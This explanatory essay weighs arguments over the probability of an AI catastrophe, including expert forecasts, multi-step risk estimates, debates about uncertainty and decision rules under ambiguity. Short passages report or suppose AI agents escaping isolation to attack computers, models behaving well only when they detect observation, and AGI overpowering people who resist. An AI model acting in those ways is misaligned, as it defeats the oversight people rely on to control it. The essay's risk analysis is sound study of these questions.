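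They are right that nobody has measured these percentages. An insurer who says that 10% of a certain kind of car will need repairs next year is relying on counts of past repairs, and no such counts exist for AGI. Hinton agrees, and told CNN that estimates like his are a "wild guess". Huang also calls the forecasting record of people who predict AI disasters horrible, and Hinton has made bad predictions. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still employ plenty of them. But forecasters who doubted AI progress also have a poor record, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

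The lack of data counts equally against low figures. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that, in the same month, Huang said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. Like Hinton, he has never observed an AGI. Taken literally, a credence of zero also means that no evidence could change his mind, because updating a probability involves multiplying it, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. He probably meant that the chance was too small to worry about. Even then, his figure covered only the next few years, so someone could accept it and still be worried about 2040.

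Huang's confidence has varied. In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", but in a podcast about the lessons of 2025 he admitted that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*). Abbass is consistently more cautious. He thinks the situation is "still controllable", but he wants governments to regulate AI, which suggests he thinks something could go wrong.

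Scientists can also investigate a danger without putting a number on it. Before the first atomic test, physicists studied how the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though nobody had ever seen that happen. Researchers can study some of the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe, such as whether a model can escape from a sandbox or whether it helps beginners make a virus, even if they can't say how likely all the steps are to happen together.

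Huang's practical advice calls for more caution than his forecasts suggest. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the Klein interview, points out that he doesn't deny the risks of AI but treats them as engineering problems, to solve by isolating systems and checking them thoroughly. He said that about 80% of Nvidia's work is checking, that AI companies should also move resources towards checking, and that a laboratory that can't control its AI must close. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) adds that Huang supports outside auditors.

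Under that advice, a developer has to show that a system is safe before releasing it. The comparison with chips makes this sound easier than it is. Nvidia's engineers can check a chip against an exact specification of what it should do, but nobody has written an exact specification of "does no serious harm" for a system that talks to millions of people and runs programs on their computers.

Huang also has a great deal of money at stake. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that he can sell more chips if AI grows quickly and with few government restrictions. He has suggested that some warnings about AI are meant to sell cybersecurity products. LeCun is raising money for a rival to language models, and companies that warn about their own models may gain from looking powerful. A speaker's motives are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they can't settle whether it is correct.

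### Six things that all have to happen

Most detailed accounts of an AI catastrophe require several things to happen in turn, and the chance that all of them happen may be small even if each is fairly likely. For example, if six independent steps each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 1 in 64.

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied this reasoning in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay he entered in a 2022 contest. He took five conditions from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and added a sixth, that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each condition was, assuming that somebody invents AGI and the earlier conditions hold.

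| Condition | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI gets into situations where it can do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
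| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of the six averages is 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, their average answer was 23.2%.

He then looked at how much people disagreed by having a computer choose one person's answer to each question at random, multiply the six answers and repeat this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product very low, because none of the other answers can be above 100%. The geometric mean of all the results was about 1.6%. About half were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or higher.

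The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and it can be far below the ordinary average. Suppose we live in one of two equally likely worlds, one with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 40% risk. The geometric mean is 2%. But if 1,000 planets were in this position, about 200 of them would have a catastrophe, so the inhabitants should put their risk at 20%. The ordinary average of Bates's results was also much higher than 1.6%, as he acknowledged, and close to the 15% that the contest's organisers had suggested. He didn't want readers to rely heavily on the 1.6%. His main point was that the world we live in is probably either much safer or much more dangerous than the average, and that researchers should try to find out which.

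Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives the wrong answer if people ignore how the steps affect each other. In April 1939 a sceptic could have listed six conditions for an atomic bomb by 1945. Fission had to release enough neutrons, a few kilograms of material had to be enough, somebody had to find a way to produce that material, a government had to pay, the engineers had to make the bomb small enough for an aircraft, and they had to finish in time. Giving each condition a 50% chance and multiplying would have produced an estimate of 1 in 64. But once Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a few kilograms would do, a government was much more likely to pay, and generous funding made the other steps more likely too.

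Such connections can have a large effect. Suppose six steps all depend on one unknown fact, which is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is false, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has an overall chance of 50%, but the chance that all six happen is about 27%, or 17 times higher than 1 in 64. For AI, the unknown fact might be how far AI will surpass people, which affects both how hard it is to control and how much damage it could do. Bates correctly asked people to assume that the earlier conditions held. But his computer then combined one person's answer with another's, which removed any tendency for people who were pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the rest.

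A low estimate for one route to catastrophe also leaves out the risk from other routes. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each add up to a risk of nearly 10%. Bates estimated the risk that an AGI gets out of control, and treated the deliberate use of AGI to cause a catastrophe as a separate matter. The answers in the table imply that, if somebody invents AGI, there is at least a 27% chance that someone will give it a catastrophic task. That person might well fail, but the chance of success adds to the total risk.

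The argument would be much stronger if someone showed that one necessary step is almost impossible. The chance that all the steps happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so a single well-supported figure of one in a million would be stronger evidence of low risk than six guesses of 50%. Nobody has found such a step for AI. Bates himself denied that a low risk is negligible. He wrote that if giving bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of killing him, he would have to think very hard about it.

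### One in a million

Suppose that someone hears all this, remains convinced by the reassuring arguments and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. He admits a 5% chance that his reasoning is unsound, and thinks that the chance of a catastrophe would then be 2%. By the formula that Ord and colleagues proposed for flawed arguments, his overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00100095

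or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so replacing his one in a million with Huang's 0% would make almost no difference.

The 5% and the 2% are only his own opinions, so this doesn't show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand. He would find the 2% hardest to defend, because it is roughly what he would have believed if he had never heard the reassuring argument. If he would have said one in 100,000, his overall estimate would be about 1.5 in a million, close to where he started. So a very low estimate can still be justified when the argument for it is in doubt, but only if there are other reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely.

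He has five arguments, but one sound argument would be enough only if it could make the risk negligible by itself, and most of them can't. If LeCun is right about language models, other kinds of AI may still be dangerous, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, attackers may still adopt AI sooner. The arguments also aren't independent, because LeCun's confidence in designers and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions both depend on organisations being careful with systems they don't fully understand. If each argument had a 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that all five were unsound would be about 1 in 3,000 only if they were independent.

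### When a tiny probability is reasonable

People are usually right to give very low probabilities to disasters. Suppose someone lists 10,000 ways humanity might die out next year. Humanity can die out only once, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and they average at most 1 in 10,000. Anyone who wants one of these possibilities taken seriously should explain why it deserves a higher probability than the rest.

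From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low probabilities for an AI catastrophe. It objects to assuming that anything bad that has happened on a small scale must have at least a 1% chance of happening on a vastly larger one. The objection is fair, since common kitchen fires don't give a city a 1% chance of burning down tonight. Similarly, the attack on Hugging Face did not show that AI could kill everyone. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance AI* makes the same point about recent incidents in general.

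The essay's mathematical argument is that in large systems, probabilities tend to move towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. But the chance that at least one of the 20 lands tails is close to 1. A catastrophe that happens only if every safeguard fails is like all the coins landing heads, provided that the safeguards fail independently. One that happens if any of thousands of developers or criminals makes the wrong choice is more like at least one coin landing tails. We can't tell from the mathematics which of these AI resembles. Physicists had the same difficulty in 1940, when a chain reaction was bound to produce either almost nothing or an explosion and the experts disagreed about which.

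The essay also argues that AI progress will slow well before anything like superintelligence, because earlier scientific and industrial revolutions all slowed eventually. Progress probably will slow at some point, since nobody can keep doubling their spending forever. But past slowdowns don't show how capable AI will be by then, and it could become dangerous first.

A very low probability of disaster is easiest to defend when nobody has described how the disaster could happen, or when the opposite outcome is just as plausible. Dropping a pencil, for example, could as easily save the world as destroy it. A very low probability is also reasonable when a well-tested theory rules out the mechanism, or when similar events have happened many times in nature without disaster, as cosmic ray collisions have in the case of particle colliders. AI has no such theory or natural record, so the case for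 a very low probability depends mostly on whether anyone has described a plausible mechanism.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about AI, told AFP that chimpanzees couldn't list the ways in which humans might wipe them out. He meant that people may be just as unable to foresee what a superintelligence would do. That may be true, but someone could use this argument alone to defend almost any fear, because it doesn't require them to explain how the harm would happen. Russell does give examples, suggesting that an AI system that treated people as obstacles might spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. He adds that these fears don't apply to current systems.

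Researchers have observed some parts of a possible route to catastrophe. Training can give models aims that nobody intended, agents have escaped from isolation and attacked computers on the internet, and Astra can find and exploit previously unknown flaws. Nobody has observed an AI system that could defeat determined efforts to stop it, or make a pathogen without human help. The people who warn of an AI catastrophe have therefore shown that it does not deserve a tiny probability by default, but not that it is likely. Someone who has followed all the evidence could still reasonably think it improbable.

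## Does uncertainty make catastrophe more likely or less likely?

People who agree that nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe still disagree about whether the uncertainty makes one more or less likely. Some think that because so many outcomes are possible, any particular disaster is improbable. Others think that building something so poorly understood will probably end badly. Several writers debated this publicly in 2023.

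### Radical agnosticism

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay about AI on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen argued that nobody can predict the medium- or long-term effects of a radically new technology. Nobody at the start of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, good or bad, and he expected AI to be no easier to predict. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism" about detailed predictions of AI catastrophe, which meant treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He wrote that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility, like every other future.

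Cowen also explained why he distrusts people who argue themselves into pessimism. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everybody dies is short and easy to tell. A story in which people adapt to AI has to cover jobs, schools, courts, wars and much else, and nobody can say in advance how all those changes will fit together. Someone who keeps comparing the two stories may find the disaster more and more believable without learning anything new about AI.

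He expected readers to object that they wouldn't board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option. He thought the long calm that most Americans have lived through was ending anyway, so a country that held back from AI would still face radical uncertainty, but without the benefits of AI, which might include help against other threats to humanity. He supported AI safety research and had funded some. But in a podcast that May, which he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people who fear AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

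On the most favourable reading, Cowen was claiming that we are ignorant about every option, including slowing down, so ignorance can't be a reason to prefer one of them. He wasn't claiming that ignorance makes us safe. This argument is partly right, because anyone who proposes a halt also has to predict what would happen next, and a halt might leave AGI development to a less careful country. But some options are easier to reverse than others. A country that waits five years can still build AGI afterwards, but if it loses control of an AGI, it may never regain it. And if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, Cowen can't either, yet he made predictions of his own, such as that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation wasn't available.

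### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would not know what it was going to do, and few would find that comforting.

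Alexander wasn't sure what the best version of Cowen's argument was, so he considered three. One was that things hardly ever wipe out humanity, so we should keep a very low estimate of the risk until someone produces strong evidence against it. Alexander answered that the estimate depends on which past cases we count. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose in the human family and the older one disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. The second count is weaker evidence than he made it sound, since a species can disappear by gradually turning into its successor. But making that objection requires arguing about what AGI resembles, which Cowen had tried to avoid.

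Another version was that people should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors' reassurances in early 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet done the studies. He thought the version closest to Cowen's own words was that so many things could happen that any one of them must be improbable.

### Counting futures

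The aliens in the starship might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or kill everyone, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists 100 such outcomes and gives each the same probability, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1%. As Alexander pointed out, a more inventive person could lower it to 0.5% by thinking of another 100 outcomes, even though the aliens would be just as dangerous.

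The same trick can make a future look worse. Someone could list only two outcomes, that humanity survives AGI or that it doesn't, and put the risk at 50%. Someone else could split the second outcome into nine disasters, such as a virus, a nuclear war and a collapse of the food supply, keep survival as a single outcome, and put the risk at 90%.

The same problem arises when we assign equal probabilities across a range of measurements instead of a list of possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of a factory that makes cubes. Suppose we know only that their sides are between 0 and 2 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is shorter than 1 centimetre is one half. But we could also describe the cubes as having volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres. If every volume is equally likely, the probability that a cube's volume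 is below 1 cubic centimetre is one eighth. A cube has a volume below 1 cubic centimetre exactly when its side is shorter than 1 centimetre, so we have assigned two different probabilities to the same outcome using the same information.

It makes sense to give each face of a die the same probability because the six faces have the same size and weight. Nobody has found a similar symmetry among the possible futures of AGI, so we have no basis for dividing them into equally likely outcomes.

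Alexander ran into this problem at the end of his reply. He wrote that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. But if bloxors might instead be flumish or trosk, and nothing can be more than one of the three, giving each a probability of 50% makes the total 150%. A probability of 50% is therefore no more neutral than 1%. Alexander didn't use this rule for his own 33% estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and his criticism of Cowen doesn't depend on it.

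### Which outcome is the default?

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, by the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco, offers a more useful way to think about ignorance. In some activities success is the default, and several things have to go wrong together to cause an accident. An airliner might crash because of bad weather, a lost radio link and a skipped checklist, any one of which would have been harmless alone. In other activities failure is the default. A new computer program usually doesn't work the first time, and fixing one fault isn't enough because another would still stop it.

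Whether it is reassuring or worrying not to know the details depends on the default outcome. A passenger who knows nothing about today's pilot or weather should still expect to land safely, while a programmer who doesn't know what is wrong with her new program should still expect it to fail. Langosco imagines Alice, who thinks AGI will probably end in disaster, and Bob, who tells her that nobody can predict the future that well. Langosco thinks the two may be equally uncertain and disagree only about the default. If so, Bob needs a concrete reason to expect success, such as a way for governments to delay AGI until researchers know how to control it.

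There are good reasons to think failure is the default for AGI. Langosco notes that people usually fail when they try something for the first time, or when a competent adversary is working against them, and he thinks AGI involves both. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that he will lose, even though he can't predict the grandmaster's moves. People might be in the same position if they built an AI system much more capable than themselves, with aims that conflicted with theirs. Developers' methods also sometimes produce behaviour that nobody wanted, as the experiments with faulty code showed.

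Other considerations suggest that catastrophe is less likely. Companies want AI that does what customers ask, because little else sells. Developers usually release systems that are only somewhat better than the last ones, so they can correct many faults while they are still minor. Humanity has also survived every technology it has invented so far, including nuclear weapons. And most AI failures, such as ordering the wrong cake, don't involve a system taking control of anything.

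As the cake example shows, the comparison with software doesn't establish that failure would be catastrophic. A rocket that explodes on its first launch has failed, but it kills nobody if the area is clear. To conclude that catastrophe is the default, one also has to argue that an AGI with the wrong aims would try to kill or overpower people, and would succeed even if they resisted. In the comments on Langosco's essay, one reader objected that default failure assumes any accident would produce a superintelligence with a random goal, which is what sceptics dispute. Another compared AGI to a bomb made from an imaginary chemical. The bomb would be terrible if it existed, but the chemical might be impossible to make or store, or might not react. Langosco agreed that his essay shouldn't by itself convince a sceptic that the risk is high.

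Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. Several precautions failed together, much as one would expect if failure were the default. But the damage was limited, and people could investigate afterwards and improve the safeguards. So there is now decent evidence that AI systems misbehave by default in some unfamiliar situations, but much less evidence that such misbehaviour leads to catastrophe by default.

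### Doubts about doom

The formula that Ord and colleagues proposed for flawed safety arguments also applies to arguments that predict disaster. Suppose a pessimist has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%. How far he should lower that figure depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely he would think catastrophe was without it.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall risk with a 20% chance of a flaw | Overall risk with a 60% chance of a flaw |
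|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 97% |
| 50% | 89% | 70% |
| 5% | 80% | 43% |

Doubt about an argument moves a person's estimate towards what they would believe without it. The pessimist can stay near 99% only if he is very sure of his argument or has other reasons to expect disaster.

Langosco sketches how someone might go from 99% to 90%. Most technical surprises would be bad, because a safety plan designed for one kind of AI may not work on another. But good surprises are also possible, such as better interpretability or stricter regulation, and he thinks these might together be worth 10%. He admits that the right adjustment could be larger or smaller. If disasters are easier to imagine than successes, as Cowen's point about stories suggests, then a researcher who finds that nearly all his scenarios end in extinction should attribute this partly to what he finds easy to imagine, and not only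 to the dangers of AI.

Langosco also argues that 90% isn't much harder to justify than 10%, since a new technology starts with a risk of almost zero. The arithmetic supports him. If somebody starts at one in a million, she needs evidence that is about 111,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't to reach 10%. To get from 10% to 90%, she needs further evidence that is only 81 times more likely. That evidence has to be new, so if she reached 10% because AI is difficult to control, she can't count that difficulty again.

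He mentions that people who were 90% sure in February 2020 that Covid would be a disaster were right, although they got many details wrong. This shows that such confidence can be reasonable, but not how often it is. In 1976, the American government prepared for a swine flu epidemic that never came.

### Three attempts to measure the risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters spent June to October estimating long-term risks and trying to persuade one another. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

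Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were supposed to bring the two groups' forecasts together, but the forecasts did not converge. The groups' track records don't show which one to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall. A clear difference in accuracy would have helped only a little, since nobody knows whether skill at forecasting the next three years carries over to forecasting as far as 2100.

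For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Assuming that organisations carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even if organisations took practical precautions, the experts gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

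This sounds far more alarming than the tournament's results, but much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The tournament defined catastrophe separately from extinction, as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. Someone could expect a catastrophe by 2030 under the Delphi definition and still think extinction almost impossible.

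Adding up the 24 answers also wouldn't give the overall risk. If the 18 larger risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they tended to happen together, the chance might be little more than 21.5%. The risks do overlap, and Saeri and colleagues note that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two headings. Psychologists have also found that people tend to give a higher total when asked about each part of a danger separately, so the length of the list may have raised the figures.

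Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The Australian trade publication IDM left out these warnings when it reported that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would count as "intolerable" under many risk frameworks. That label suits a measured accident rate better than an average of opinions. Saeri and colleagues themselves cite the tournament's 3% without mentioning the superforecasters' 0.38%.

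The highest of these estimates comes from one person, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 3 October 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (Irving, 2026), he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He doesn't claim precision, and says the number reflects how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he uses the estimate to argue for a pause.

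| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament (median) | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament (median) | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts (average) | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
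| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |

Unresolved debates can imply a risk above or below 50%, depending on how they combine. Suppose two independent debates are each equally likely to turn out well or badly. The risk is 25% if everyone dies only when both turn out badly, and 75% if one bad answer is enough. Irving's estimate therefore depends on how he thinks the debates combine, and readers can learn more from his reasons than from the number.

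### Are such numbers any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore figures like these. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do, together with data on thousands of small impacts, to estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit the Earth. Without records or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgment and point to a good track record. They think that only judgment is available for extinction by AI, and that forecasters' track records can't support it.

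They give a thought experiment to show why. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another knows it too but never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the truth is one in a million. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under a common scoring rule to show reliably that the first is better. On the same assumptions, if both forecast the same events, roughly 1,000 events with true probabilities below 1% would be enough. But nobody has a record of 1,000 comparable forecasts about global disasters, so the objection still holds for extinction.

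The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a report on a survey of AI researchers, cites a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. They gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some other rare events. Perhaps many people who say 5% mean "small", or perhaps seeing the examples made people answer too low. The survey itself found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks tended to give higher figures. Studying the subject may reveal a danger, or worried people may study it more.

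Readers can also misunderstand the answers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. Their own limit would then be around 1 in 7,000, so even they found a number useful for explaining what they meant.

They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who believe in the power of AI are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention reasons to suspect underestimates too, but leave those aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom has to justify the restriction. That principle is about government and isn't evidence that the risk is low. It could also be used to argue for restricting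 AGI, since a company that builds it exposes bystanders to a danger they never agreed to.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would work across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but leave the argument for this to a later essay. A reader commented that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked how they could be confident about the effects of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader thought that policies should also help if the risk is high.

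Policymakers who refuse to estimate the chance of a catastrophe still have to decide whether to take precautions. Suppose a minister is considering a safety test that would cost AI companies $1 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If she compares average costs and benefits, the test is worth requiring when that chance is above 0.1%. If she rejects it as too expensive, she is acting as though the chance is lower. She would require the test whether the chance was 3% or 50%, so she doesn't need to know which figure is right. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for deciding on a cheap precaution but useless for deciding on an expensive one. Even the cheap precaution is open to dispute, because a quarter of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction close to zero.

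### Talking to people who distrust the odds

Some of the disagreement is about how people should state predictions. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested in 2023 that people follow different norms when they talk about unprecedented events. Some report whatever probability their own picture of AI implies. Others hold back because they suspect that the whole picture may be wrong, including the questions it is meant to answer. Ngo calls this following Knightian norms. If someone in the first group announces a 90% chance of doom, a listener who follows Knightian norms hears a claim to see the future better than any human can. The two then argue about whether such predictions are possible instead of discussing AI.

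Ngo recommends that the speaker instead say he has thought about AI a great deal and sees very few plausible ways for people to survive it. The listener might translate that into a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, but whichever she chooses, she can ask what is wrong with the ways he has considered. Ngo accepts that the disagreement about uncertainty sometimes affects what people should do, since someone who expects more surprises will put more effort into preparing for them.

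The drawback of using words instead of numbers is that people may not notice they disagree about the size of a risk. Alexander complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" might mean 1% or 33%, and a government might respond very differently to each. A speaker can give both a figure and the reason for it. An engineer might put the risk at 20%, mostly because nobody can tell whether a model behaves well only when it detects signs that people are watching, and add that a reliable test for this would lower her estimate to 5%. Colleagues who think 20% is absurd can still work on developing that test.

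## How should one decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

A rough estimate of the danger may be enough to justify a cheap safety test but not to settle whether anyone should build AGI now or later. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities.

### The Ellsberg paradox

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour. The mix in the other is unknown, so it could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A player who correctly bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns wins $100.

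Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn whose contents they know. Suppose a woman prefers the known urn whether she bets on red or on black. If she is acting on probabilities, her preference when betting on red means she thinks red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. Black then has more than a 50% chance there, so she should prefer the unknown urn when she bets on black. No probabilities fit both of her choices. Knight had thought that someone who didn't know the mix would in practice have to act as if the colours were equally likely.

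Ellsberg also described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets adds the same prize in the same cases, so it shouldn't change which bet is better. The statistician Leonard Savage called this the sure-thing principle and built a theory of rational choice on it. When Ellsberg tested him, Savage made choices that broke his own principle, and on reflection he wanted to keep those choices.

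Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about how good their information is, as well as which outcomes it makes likely. He called poor information ambiguous, and pointed out that even plentiful information can be ambiguous if its sources are unreliable or disagree. Estimates of the risk from AI are ambiguous in this way. Ellsberg thought many people respond to ambiguity by acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, without expecting the worst.

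Other theorists thought such people were making a mistake. One argument is that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to choose her colour. If 70 of the balls are red, she wins 70% of the time when the coin picks red and 30% of the time when it picks black. Her overall chance of winning is 50%, whatever the mix. But this works only for someone who can bet on either colour, and nobody can arrange to win if AI causes a catastrophe.

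### Four rules for one decision

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company proceed with a new technology now or make it wait. The technology will turn out to be either safe or unsafe, and the numbers show how good each result would be, in made-up units.

| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | +10 | −1,000 |
| Delay | +8 | −100 |

If the technology is safe, delay makes the outcome two units worse because people get the benefits later. If it isn't, delay gives researchers time to prevent most of the harm.

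The most common rule is to maximise expected utility. The government multiplies the value of each result by its best guess at the probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the higher total. If p is the probability that the technology is not safe, the totals are

Proceed: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Delay: 8(1 − p) − 100p = 8 − 108p

Delay is better when 902p is more than 2, or when p is above about 0.22%. A government that puts the danger at 1% should therefore delay, and one that puts it at 0.1% should proceed. This rule uses everything the government believes, but it treats a hunch of 0.1% the same as a 0.1% accident rate measured over a million flights.

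Maximin doesn't use probabilities. The government chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Since −100 is better than −1,000, it delays, and it would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a trillion.

Under minimax regret, a rule that Savage suggested, the government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse the outcome is than what the other choice would have given. If the government delays and the technology is safe, its regret is 2, because it gets 8 instead of 10. Proceeding would leave it with a regret of 900 if the technology is not safe, so it delays.

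Ellsberg noted that people who follow minimax regret can't rank their options consistently, because adding another option may change the order of the first two. Suppose the company also offers to rush, for +1,500 if the technology is safe and −3,000 if it isn't. Compared with the 1,500 it could have had, the government's largest regret becomes 1,492 for delaying and 1,490 for proceeding. The government still rejects rushing, which has a largest regret of 2,900, but the offer has changed its choice from delaying to proceeding.

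Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that allows for Ellsberg's findings. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a set of them. She works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest figure. If she thinks the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 red balls, the lowest expected value of a $100 bet on either colour is $40. The same bet on the known urn is worth $50, so she prefers the known urn for both colours.

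In a 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses in this way. One condition is that if a person finds two bets equally good, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. An example of such a mixture is half a bet on red and half a bet on black, which pays $50 whichever ball comes out. Another condition is that mixing each of two options with the same sure payment never reverses her preference between them. The other conditions are more ordinary, such as ranking options consistently.

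Suppose the government thinks the chance of danger is between 0.01% and 5%. Both options are worth least at 5%, where proceeding is worth −40.5 and delaying 2.6, so it delays. If the top of the range is 0.1%, proceeding is worth 8.99 and delaying 7.89, so it proceeds. In this example, maxmin expected utility gives the same answer as ordinary expected utility at the top of the range. People who couldn't agree on a best guess may therefore argue instead about the highest probability worth considering. The theorem can't settle that, because it only describes how a person chooses once her set of probabilities is given.

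*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines this rule with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Neither option passes that test if the range is 0.01% to 5%, because proceeding is better at 0.01% and delaying is better at 5%. If the range were 0.3% to 5%, delaying would be better throughout, and people with very different estimates could agree on it. Delaying would be better at both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament, but only because of the numbers in the table, which nobody has measured for AGI.

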